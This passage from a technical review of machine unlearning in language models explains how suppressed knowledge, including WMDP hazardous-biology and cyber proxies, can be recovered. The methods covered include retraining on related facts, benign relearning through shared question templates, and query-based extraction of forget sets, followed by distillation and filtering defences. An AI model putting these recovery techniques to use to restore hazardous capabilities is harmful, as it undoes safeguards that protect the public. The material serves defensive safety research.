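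They recovered most of the loss by erasing less. Their variant of LEACE removes only what the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and leaves the association between diagnosis and tube in place. The linear classifier's score rose to 0.865, and the attacker who knew the diagnosis did about as well as before, at 0.767. This suits a hospital that has already decided to share the diagnosis, but it would not suit an employer, because the association between occupation and gender may be what the employer's model should not use.

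## How unlearned knowledge is recovered

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights, so an attacker can do more than train a classifier on the activations. Anyone with a copy of the unlearned model can train it further and see whether the lost knowledge comes back. With most methods it does, often even when the new training text does not contain that knowledge.

### Three unlearning objectives

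Developers usually unlearn by fine-tuning, and the main methods differ in the quantity that this training reduces. Let L_forget and L_retain be the model's ordinary training loss on the forget set and the retain set. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual text. Gradient difference reduces

−L_forget + α · L_retain

Because of the minus sign, training makes the forget set less probable, while the second term protects what the retain set covers. The coefficient α sets the balance, and α = 0 gives plain gradient ascent. The forget term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million improves it exactly as much as the earlier cut from certainty to one in a thousand. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and can ruin its general abilities. Negative preference optimization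 (NPO), a popular variant, levels off instead. If p is the probability of the answer now and p₀ its probability before unlearning, NPO's forget term is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. This term approaches zero as p does, so an answer that the model has almost stopped giving has almost no further effect on training.

RMU changes the activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a 2024 paper of that title, gives its objective as the sum of two averages, one over the forget set and one over the retain set:

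avg_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · avg_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the representation of a token t (a word or word fragment) at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the representation of the same token in the original model, u is a fixed random vector, and c sets its length. The first average pushes the representations of all hazardous text towards a single meaningless point, c·u, and the second keeps those of all other text close to their original values. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, illustrate the effect with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every token reached c·u, the later layers would receive the same representation for both parents and would give the same answer about each. In practice, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, certain keywords trigger RMU's distortion,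 which then affects all the tokens that follow. A model that reacts this way must still recognize the topic.

A developer can also train the model on wrong answers. For a question with four options, the developer writes a false statement from each of the three wrong options, such as a wrong founding year for the WHO, and trains on all three in the ordinary way, again with a retain term. If this worked perfectly, the model would divide its probability among the wrong options and give the right one none, so an attacker could recover the answer by picking the least likely option.

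Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. They count gradient difference and NPO as removal methods, and RMU and training on wrong answers as suppression methods. They also review evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge only suppress it.

### Why fast relearning is ambiguous

The obvious test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forgotten topic and measure its accuracy. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for nine methods, using the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge. The unlearned models started between 20% and 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Under one training setting, all nine reached at least 61% after an average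 of 70 steps or fewer. With the gentlest setting, however, a model protected by TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, was still at 31% after 510 steps, so a developer who tried only that setting would have overestimated the protection.

These results show that the protection is easy to undo, but not that the knowledge was still in the weights, since the model may have relearned it during fine-tuning. This can happen even when the new training data leaves out the forgotten facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). Even an oracle model regained some of the deleted facts from the rest of the graph, so the study counts only recovery beyond the oracle's.

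A failure to relearn is also ambiguous, because it can result from general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP questions after modest retraining. Some other models regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that rules out re-teaching:

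1. The developer chooses facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, and splits them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. The developer unlearns both sets together.
3. The attacker retrains the unlearned model on T alone.
4. The attacker measures the model's accuracy on V.

If unlearning taught the model to withhold a whole class of facts, retraining it on some of them (T) may undo that habit and bring back others (V) as well. Since T contains no information about V, any facts in V that return must have stayed in the weights.

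Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion weights. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers on four collections of facts:

| Collection | Content | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories that share little information | Pretraining |
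| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP without overlapping questions or questions that test skills | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

Each collection had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, formed T and the fifth formed V. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not appear to have unlearned the material merely by failing on one format. The main results cover unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%.

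The measure of success is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model is also retrained, because practice with the question format can raise accuracy by itself. For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on knowledge from pretraining. This figure includes correct guesses. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, a rate of 88%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which already gives a rate of 36%. Of the 45 points that knowledge adds, the unlearned model has recovered 36.6, or 81%.

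Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years questions until accuracy on the retained material had fallen to 25%, and retraining on T still brought back most of the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's developers had released.

The birthdays were the exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong answers were below 35%. To check that V can't be inferred from T, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate of 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, in a way that further fine-tuning easily reverses. Many unlearning benchmarks use facts that researchers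 have added by fine-tuning, so these benchmarks may make methods look more thorough than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

A second experiment with birthdays tested whether the attack could recover facts that had been suppressed individually. Deeb and Roger trained the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze that half, so the knowledge had to stay there, and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to distinguish between individuals. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and remained at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

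Deeb and Roger state the limits of the test plainly. Let θ be the original weights and U_{T∪V} the unlearning procedure for both sets. Ideally, a method's score would be

max over attacks A of Accuracy_V(A_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))

which is the accuracy on V after the best possible attack that uses T. Retraining is only one such attack, so a low score cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, restoring T might do nothing for V. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, which makes it unsuitable for broad skills. Nobody can easily split the ability to program into two halves that share no information.

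### Methods built to resist relearning

Good scores on ordinary forgetting tests do not predict resistance to recovery. In a comparison of eight methods on questions about invented authors, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 for its own method, also called BLADE, and 0.83 for the next best, PDU. Both methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the T and V test on Llama 3.1 8B and compared older methods with newer ones. MLP Breaking trains certain sublayers, which may store much of a model's factual knowledge, until their outputs on the forget set no longer point in the original direction. CIR, introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), confines the weight changes to what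 is specific to the unwanted facts by first subtracting the patterns common to many texts. Xiao and colleagues' own addition, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the most common patterns from the representations before it computes the loss. In the table, each cell gives accuracy on V after unlearning and then after retraining on T:

| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Years |
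|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The older methods fail much as they did in 2024. The combination of all three newer techniques stays within six points of its starting level, and it lowers general knowledge (accuracy on MMLU) only from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%, whereas RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Xiao and colleagues then tried a harder attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. This attack is useful as a measurement, although an attacker who had the original model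 would not need the unlearned one. It fully restored accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in a model unlearned by gradient ascent, but accuracy on those questions reached only 28.7% with the combined method.

This is a large improvement, but there are reasons for caution. The two WMDP subsets have 203 and 144 questions, so V contains only about 41 and 29 questions. Accuracy in the table is the average probability given to the right option. A model that always gave the right option 31% and the other three 23% each would score 31%, even though it ranked the right answer first every time. Most importantly, Deeb and Roger warned that retraining on T may miss knowledge that a model hides fact by fact, and CIR and MCU deliberately concentrate their changes on what distinguishes one text from another. Removing the knowledge would produce low recovery on V, but hiding each fact separately could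 also produce it.

A comparison with an oracle avoids part of this difficulty. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes training updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately, as ordinary updates do. The researchers unlearned a tenth of a data set, retrained the model on a random tenth of that forget set, and measured how easily it could complete an answer from the beginning of that answer. With NPO as the objective, the new updates kept the model close to the oracle throughout the retraining. The test covered only this limited amount of retraining, and a more persistent attacker might recover more.

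Other methods are designed to slow the attacker down. They improve tamper resistance, the amount of further training or internal modification that a safeguard withstands, but they need not remove any knowledge. For example, SpecDef, developed by Rosati and colleagues, greatly enlarges some of the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs, and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs stay the same, so it keeps all its knowledge, but further training can proceed only in very small steps. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about a broad class of such defences, including their own, can restore normal training speed using resources proportional to the model's size.

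Such delays can also depend on the attacker's choice of training algorithm. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method that slows relearning by plain gradient descent. With Adam, a more common algorithm, an image generator unlearned with this method was about as easy to retrain as those unlearned with existing methods. RepNoise, another method meant to obstruct fine-tuning, showed a similar weakness. After a wider search over training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model gave.

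### Recovery through harmless data

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text does not concern the forgotten facts. Researchers call this benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

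Training an unlearned model on related text can restore more of the forgotten material than training it on unrelated text, but most of this advantage seems to come from longer training. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, even text of little relevance restored some forgotten material, and more relevant text restored more. Yoon and colleagues found that the sets of training text differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. Once every set had the same number of training steps, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. However, the score in these tests measures overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so part of the increase may reflect a return to fluent prose rather than recovery of the facts.

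Their main experiment avoids this problem by counting only complete names. It used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model that had learned all of them unlearned ten authors, and Yoon and colleagues then tried to recover those authors' names in two ways. One training set asked about the same authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions about names. They measured similarity of form by

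similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to those forgotten questions, against 0.23 for the first training set.

Similar form mattered more than shared topic for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other people restored the missing names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though such questions can contain the names. The questions about other people could not have taught the missing names, so, by the same reasoning as in the T and V test, the names must still have been in the weights.

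Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the uniform wording of the forgotten questions about names. The questions contain the phrase "the full name of the author born in", followed by a place, and the answers repeat most of it. Unlearning lowered the probability of this template more than that of the names, and retraining on any text with the same template restores it. Yoon and colleagues therefore had another language model paraphrase these questions before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names did not return at any point during retraining. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16. Paraphrasing takes little extra work, but the facts in TOFU were added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining.

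Benign relearning is also a practical problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A company can reject training data about a forbidden topic, but it has no obvious reason to reject harmless questions that share a sentence pattern with the forget set.

### Forgotten faces

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also store knowledge in the component that processes the picture. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made one such model unlearn three of ten celebrities and then showed it their photographs. Some methods only stopped the model from producing names. After unlearning with RAZOR, it named the forgotten people in 6% of the photographs, but it said yes 93% of the time when asked whether a photograph showed a particular one of them. A general tendency to answer yes could explain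 some of those yes answers.

Hints in the question also helped models recover forgotten names. One hint described a football manager as a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams. After RMU, such hints raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 79%. They raised the original model's accuracy only from 77% to 90%, so they did more than make guessing easier. After HFRU, which retrains the image component to avoid the forgotten names, accuracy stayed below 1% with or without hints.

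Fine-tuning on photographs of the people the model had been made to forget reversed most unlearning methods. For SLUG, 1% of the photographs undid more than 80% of the forgetting, while reversing Mmunlearner took about half of them. With only three people to recognize, even a dozen photographs can teach the model their faces again, so these figures don't show whether fine-tuning recovered suppressed knowledge or taught it anew. The T and V test avoids this ambiguity.

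Training on up to 1,000 unrelated images did not restore the names. The model named the forgotten people even less often and also became worse at naming the people it was supposed to remember. This differs from the results for text, possibly because the new images and questions had too little in common with the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues' findings would suggest this explanation, but Lin and colleagues did not test it.

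### What unlearning reveals about the forget set

Some attackers want to know what a developer made the model forget, and may not need the answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the connection.

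To measure the risk, Au and colleagues wrote a program that is given some of the retained questions and can otherwise only send questions to the model and read its replies. It combines names and question patterns from the retained material, looks for unusual refusals, and concentrates on the combinations that produce them. They tested it on three language models, three unlearning methods and three data sets. When the unlearning target was one person or one pair of related entities, the program identified it in every run. It also reconstructed an average of 86% to 95% of the unlearned questions, depending on the data set. Between 58% and 68% of its reconstructions were correct, so an attacker would still have to sort out the false ones. On the largest data set, it needed 5,000 of about 804,000 possible queries.

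Suppressing the answers more thoroughly did not prevent the program from reconstructing the forgotten questions. On one data set, models unlearned with NPO produced no part of the forgotten answers, yet the program reconstructed 96% of the questions. LUNAR, which makes a model respond to forgotten material as it does to unfamiliar material, reduced the average reconstruction rate to 78%. The attack depends on the forgotten names also appearing in material that the attacker knows the model has retained.

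Someone with access to the weights can look for fainter traces. In one test, researchers add random noise to some training examples, unlearn those examples, and check whether the noise still correlates with the gradients the model produces. Shkabrii and colleagues report that PINT, their own method, was the only one they compared that made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. PINT makes the last hidden representation of the preceding text statistically independent of the token that comes next. It measures dependence with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent, so it can detect the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind. They prove that

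M − M₀ ≤ C · √HSIC

where M is the share of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly, M₀ is the share it would get right by guessing, and C depends on how abruptly its predictions change between nearby representations. The bound applies to the model's current weights. Further training can raise both HSIC and C, so a low value before release does not limit what an attacker could recover by retraining.

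## Why further training hides knowledge instead of deleting it

Objectives such as gradient difference and NPO depend only on the probabilities a model assigns to text. Many different settings of the weights produce the same probabilities, so they all get the same score, even though some no longer contain the unwanted knowledge and others contain it but keep it from affecting the output. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and developers stop when performance on the forget set is low enough. Training therefore tends to end close to the original weights, which favors hiding a fact, because that usually takes a smaller change than removing everything that encodes it. RMU's objective depends on the activations of one layer instead of the outputs, but a small change that hides the knowledge can satisfy it too.

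### An example with two weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use a model with only two weights, a and b, to show that identical outputs can go with very different prospects for relearning. The input x is +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model's output is a·b·x, so it answers correctly when ab = 1. An unlearning objective that pushes the output towards zero is

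½(ab)²

The product ab is 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, and also when both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 in both cases. Relearning reduces ½(ab − 1)², whose gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. One training step of size 1 from a = 0 and b = 1 raises a to 1 and restores every answer. If both weights are 0, both gradients are also 0, so the model never relearns.

Ordinary training usually leaves one of the two weights nonzero. With very small steps, unlearning lowers a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. Suppose the model starts with a = 0.5 and b = 2. When a is nearly 0, b is still about 1.94, the square root of 2² − 0.5². If b represents the stored knowledge and a the access to it, unlearning has removed nearly all of the access but only about 3% of the knowledge. Relearning with small steps also keeps a² − b² constant, so it returns the weights to exactly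 0.5 and 2. Large networks also multiply the weights of successive layers together, but this exact arithmetic does not apply to them.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. They pretrained a model on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurred in a string. Pretraining included many questions about the letter "a" but very few about "b". They then fine-tuned the model to count only "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model that could already count "a" just had to add one.

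The fine-tuned models quickly got worse at reporting the number of "a"s. But after Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the models could count "a" again, and their performance on "b" fell. Linear probes could also recover the number of "a"s from the models' layers. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localized change a "wrapper" around a capability that remains underneath.

When the fine-tuned models were trained on the original task again, they regained perfect accuracy at counting "a" after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count "b" needed about 4,500. When pretraining had covered "b" well, recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps.

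The evidence for a wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of training steps) one hundredth of that used in pretraining. At one tenth of the pretraining rate, linear probes were less able to recover the old count from models whose pretraining data rarely included "b". Fine-tuning can therefore damage the capability beneath the wrapper if it changes the weights enough.

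A second experiment came closer to unlearning. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them not to write plot twists. They compared these models with a control trained only on stories without twists. Another language model judged that 12% of the control's stories had a twist, the same share as for one of the fine-tuned models. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model wrote twists more often, in 56% of its stories against the control's 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, but after 3,000 the control had caught up, with 75% for the fine-tuned model and 81% for the control. Models fine-tuned by other methods had a similar advantage, though several of them began with more twists than the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from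 a small sample of stories.

### Inside unlearned models

Larger language models show similar signs after unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the representations of the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The representations remain almost identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only in the later ones. This suggests that unlearning mainly changed how the model turns its representations into words. The evidence is indirect, however, because a small change in a representation could remove an important detail.

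Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested the later layers more directly. They gave the same question to an original model and an unlearned copy, and replaced the copy's activations at an intermediate layer with the original's. The copy then answered about as accurately as the original, even in some cases where unlearning had also changed its later layers. Those layers could evidently still process the knowledge, but the original's activations may already have contained the answer, so this test alone does not show that the copy had kept the knowledge. In a further test, they recovered part of the lost accuracy using only information from the unlearned model, which suggests that it had retained some of the knowledge.

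Ren and colleagues review evidence that models unlearned by gradient ascent still recognize the forgotten material and respond by answering as if they didn't know it. One experiment compared questions about TOFU's invented authors that the model had unlearned, retained, or never seen. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the model should have treated the unlearned questions like the never-seen ones. Instead, the retained and never-seen questions stayed close together in representation space, while the unlearned ones moved far away from both. The more effective the unlearning appeared, the wider this separation tended to be. When the researchers put an unlearned question and an ordinary one in the same prompt, the model also failed the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models that had unlearned the answer to a question could still give it when the prompt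 contained only part of that question.

Gradient ascent raises the model's error when the forgotten text appears in the prompt, and a model can meet that objective by detecting the text. Which weights change doesn't seem to matter much. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which unlearning worked equally well when it could modify only randomly chosen regions of the network. If the usual tests give the same result wherever the change is made, passing them is poor evidence that unlearning changed the weights that store the knowledge.

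A block of this kind can also be fragile. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves a model at a "sharp" minimum, a setting of the weights where the unlearning loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Relearning makes small changes of this sort. One remedy, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights θ that minimize

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

where L is the unlearning loss, δ is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest change considered. The model must then perform well on the unlearning objective even after the worst small change. This makes the block harder to dislodge but still does not require the knowledge underneath to disappear, and Lee and colleagues found that SAM's protection weakened considerably under longer relearning.

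### Copying an oracle

Lee and colleagues tested whether these methods fail only because their objectives are crude. They trained a model on the best possible target, the outputs of an oracle that had never learned the unwanted capability.

In the language experiment, a model with 100 million weights trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million weights trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, along with ordinary English text. Its oracle trained on more English in place of the multiplication and division.

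Lee and colleagues then trained each of the original models, which they call reference models, to copy its oracle's predictions on both the wanted and the unwanted material. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, where p(w) is the probability the oracle gives to w as the next token and q(w) is the probability the copying model gives it. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In both experiments it fell almost to zero, so anyone comparing only outputs would have found it very hard to tell the reference model from the oracle.

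Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues also distilled each oracle into a second student with the same architecture as the first but random initial weights. They then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model had been trained on. They repeated the fine-tuning at ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery.

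In both experiments, the student that started as the reference model relearned much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The randomly initialized student relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two students had the same teacher, the same training text and nearly the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something in the inherited weights that the copying left in place. Similarly, in the two-weight example, a = 0 with b = 1 and a = 0 with b = 0 give identical outputs but different gradients.

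### Distillation after unlearning

A developer with a large model has no oracle to copy, but the result suggests a method. The developer can suppress the capability by ordinary unlearning, then distill the suppressed model into a new, randomly initialized one. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that no longer affects them.

Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability when the input is forget-set material. All the distilled models relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than the models that had only undergone unlearning, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The developer needs labelled examples only for the unlearning step, since distillation can use the original training data without labels for the unwanted parts.

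The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. After RMU, the teacher scored 6.8% on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% after MaxEnt. A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so a teacher that retains some of the unwanted capability, or has lost too much of its other ability, is a poor starting point.

Distillation also needs to be tested for how quickly the model relearns the suppressed knowledge. *DUET* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to imitate a teacher whose prompt tells it to refuse questions on a topic. The trained model holds up better than its teacher when a user tells it to ignore previous instructions. This is useful, but Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that a student that starts with the original weights can behave perfectly and still relearn that knowledge quickly.

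Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the set of weights after unlearning, and N is a set of random weights like those used to start a new network. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. With α = β = 1, the weights are completely random. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it has regained at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

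More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing power used, and even light damage (α = 0.2) helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computing power of that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

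The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights that Google had already pretrained. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. Relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about five percentage points, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well. The experiment used α = 0.25 because the model could not recover from more damage. Its MMLU accuracy was 55% originally. After distillation, it was 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35, and 25%, no better than guessing, with α = 0.6.

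Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining data, whereas repairing the small models at α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. A company with its own data and enough computing power might do better, but we can't tell from experiments on models of up to two billion weights. UNDO's student also starts as a damaged copy of its teacher. This could matter because hidden traits can pass through a teacher's outputs to a student with the same initialization, as Sharma and Trivedi note.

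### Stored knowledge or useful features

A model may relearn quickly because its general features suit the task, even if it retained none of the unwanted knowledge, much as a Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese quickly without ever having known it. In the two-weight example, b might be a feature the model learned for some other purpose, and a might have been 0 from the start. Learning the answer would still take a single step, although the model had never known it. Rosati and colleagues use a one-weight example to prove that zero mutual information between a model and the unwanted material does not by itself guarantee that learning the material will take more than one step.

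They also found a large effect of this kind in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it on a classification task, trained it further to lose the task (here called scrubbing), and counted the steps it needed to recover. They compared it with two models that had never learned the task, one with BERT-Tiny's usual pretraining and one with random weights.

| Model | Accuracy before relearning | Steps to recover |
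|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task, then scrubbed | 53.4% | 252 |
| Pretrained, but never trained on the task | about 50% | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | more than 1,000 |

The model that had never learned the task learned it more than three times as fast as the scrubbed model relearned it. Without this comparison, the gap between 252 steps and more than 1,000 would have looked like strong evidence of stored knowledge. The comparison isn't perfect, since the model that had never learned the task was also worse at what the scrubbed model was meant to retain. But pretraining alone can clearly make learning fast. Rosati and colleagues then rescaled some of one scrubbed model's weights without changing any of its outputs, and its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how the network represents a function, not only on what it has learned.

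Results from image classifiers also support the rival explanation. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), models retrained without one class of image scored 0% on that class. After one relearning attack, they scored between 39% and 86% on it, depending on the class, with almost no loss on the others.

A model can also retain information that barely speeds up relearning. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, a single weight first learns a label that is +1 or −1, and later training on other data shrinks the weight towards zero. If each step closes a tenth of the gap between the weight and its target, the weight is 0.1 or −0.1 after learning the label and about 0.0005 or −0.0005 after 50 further steps. The output is then practically zero and relearning takes almost as long as learning from nothing, but the label can still be read with certainty from the sign of the weight.

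An oracle is a fairer control than a network with random weights. Lee and colleagues' oracle had learned the same English as the reference model, so features learned from English cannot explain why the copied reference model recovered Korean faster than the oracle. Features specific to Korean, such as knowledge of its grammar, could explain the difference, but when the target is a broad skill, such features are a large part of what the developer wanted to remove. The scale of the weights might also account for some of the difference. Testing ten learning rates reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it, because a single learning rate for the whole network cannot correct for differences in scale between its parts.

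Other comparisons with an oracle have given mixed results. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of what they had unlearned. With photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than an oracle retrained without the forgotten material, but with handwritten digits, every one recovered less. Some unlearning methods may therefore make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the material.

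The T and V test separates the two explanations better because it checks which knowledge returns rather than how fast it returns. General features cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the new examples lack, such as the invented authors' names that returned after training on questions about other authors. Yoon and colleagues also found that training on those questions changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten names would, which helps explain how it can undo the suppression without supplying the names. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a similar result for hazardous knowledge, in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its lost capabilities, though those examples could hardly have taught them.

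The rival explanation cannot account for facts that return in this way, but unlearned facts do not always return. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not resurface after training on the retain set, which rules out one easy way to recover them.

If someone who wants to misuse a model already has suitable training material, it makes little difference whether the model remembers a capability or learns it quickly. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) therefore treats acquiring a capability that the released model never had as a separate problem from recovering one that it did have. Even perfect removal would solve only the problem of recovery.

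## What filtering the training data achieves

Filtering tries to prevent hidden knowledge by removing unwanted material before training. A perfect filter would produce an oracle model, but real filters miss some unwanted material and delete some harmless material. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the material that was filtered out. The value of filtering therefore depends on how much of the unwanted material the model learns anyway, and on how much further training it takes to teach it the rest.

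### A pipeline for hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They used a keyword search followed by a slower classifier.

The team built the keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats, which the developers of WMDP had collected. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, some as specific as "filoviruses" and others as general as "bioinformatics".

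Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

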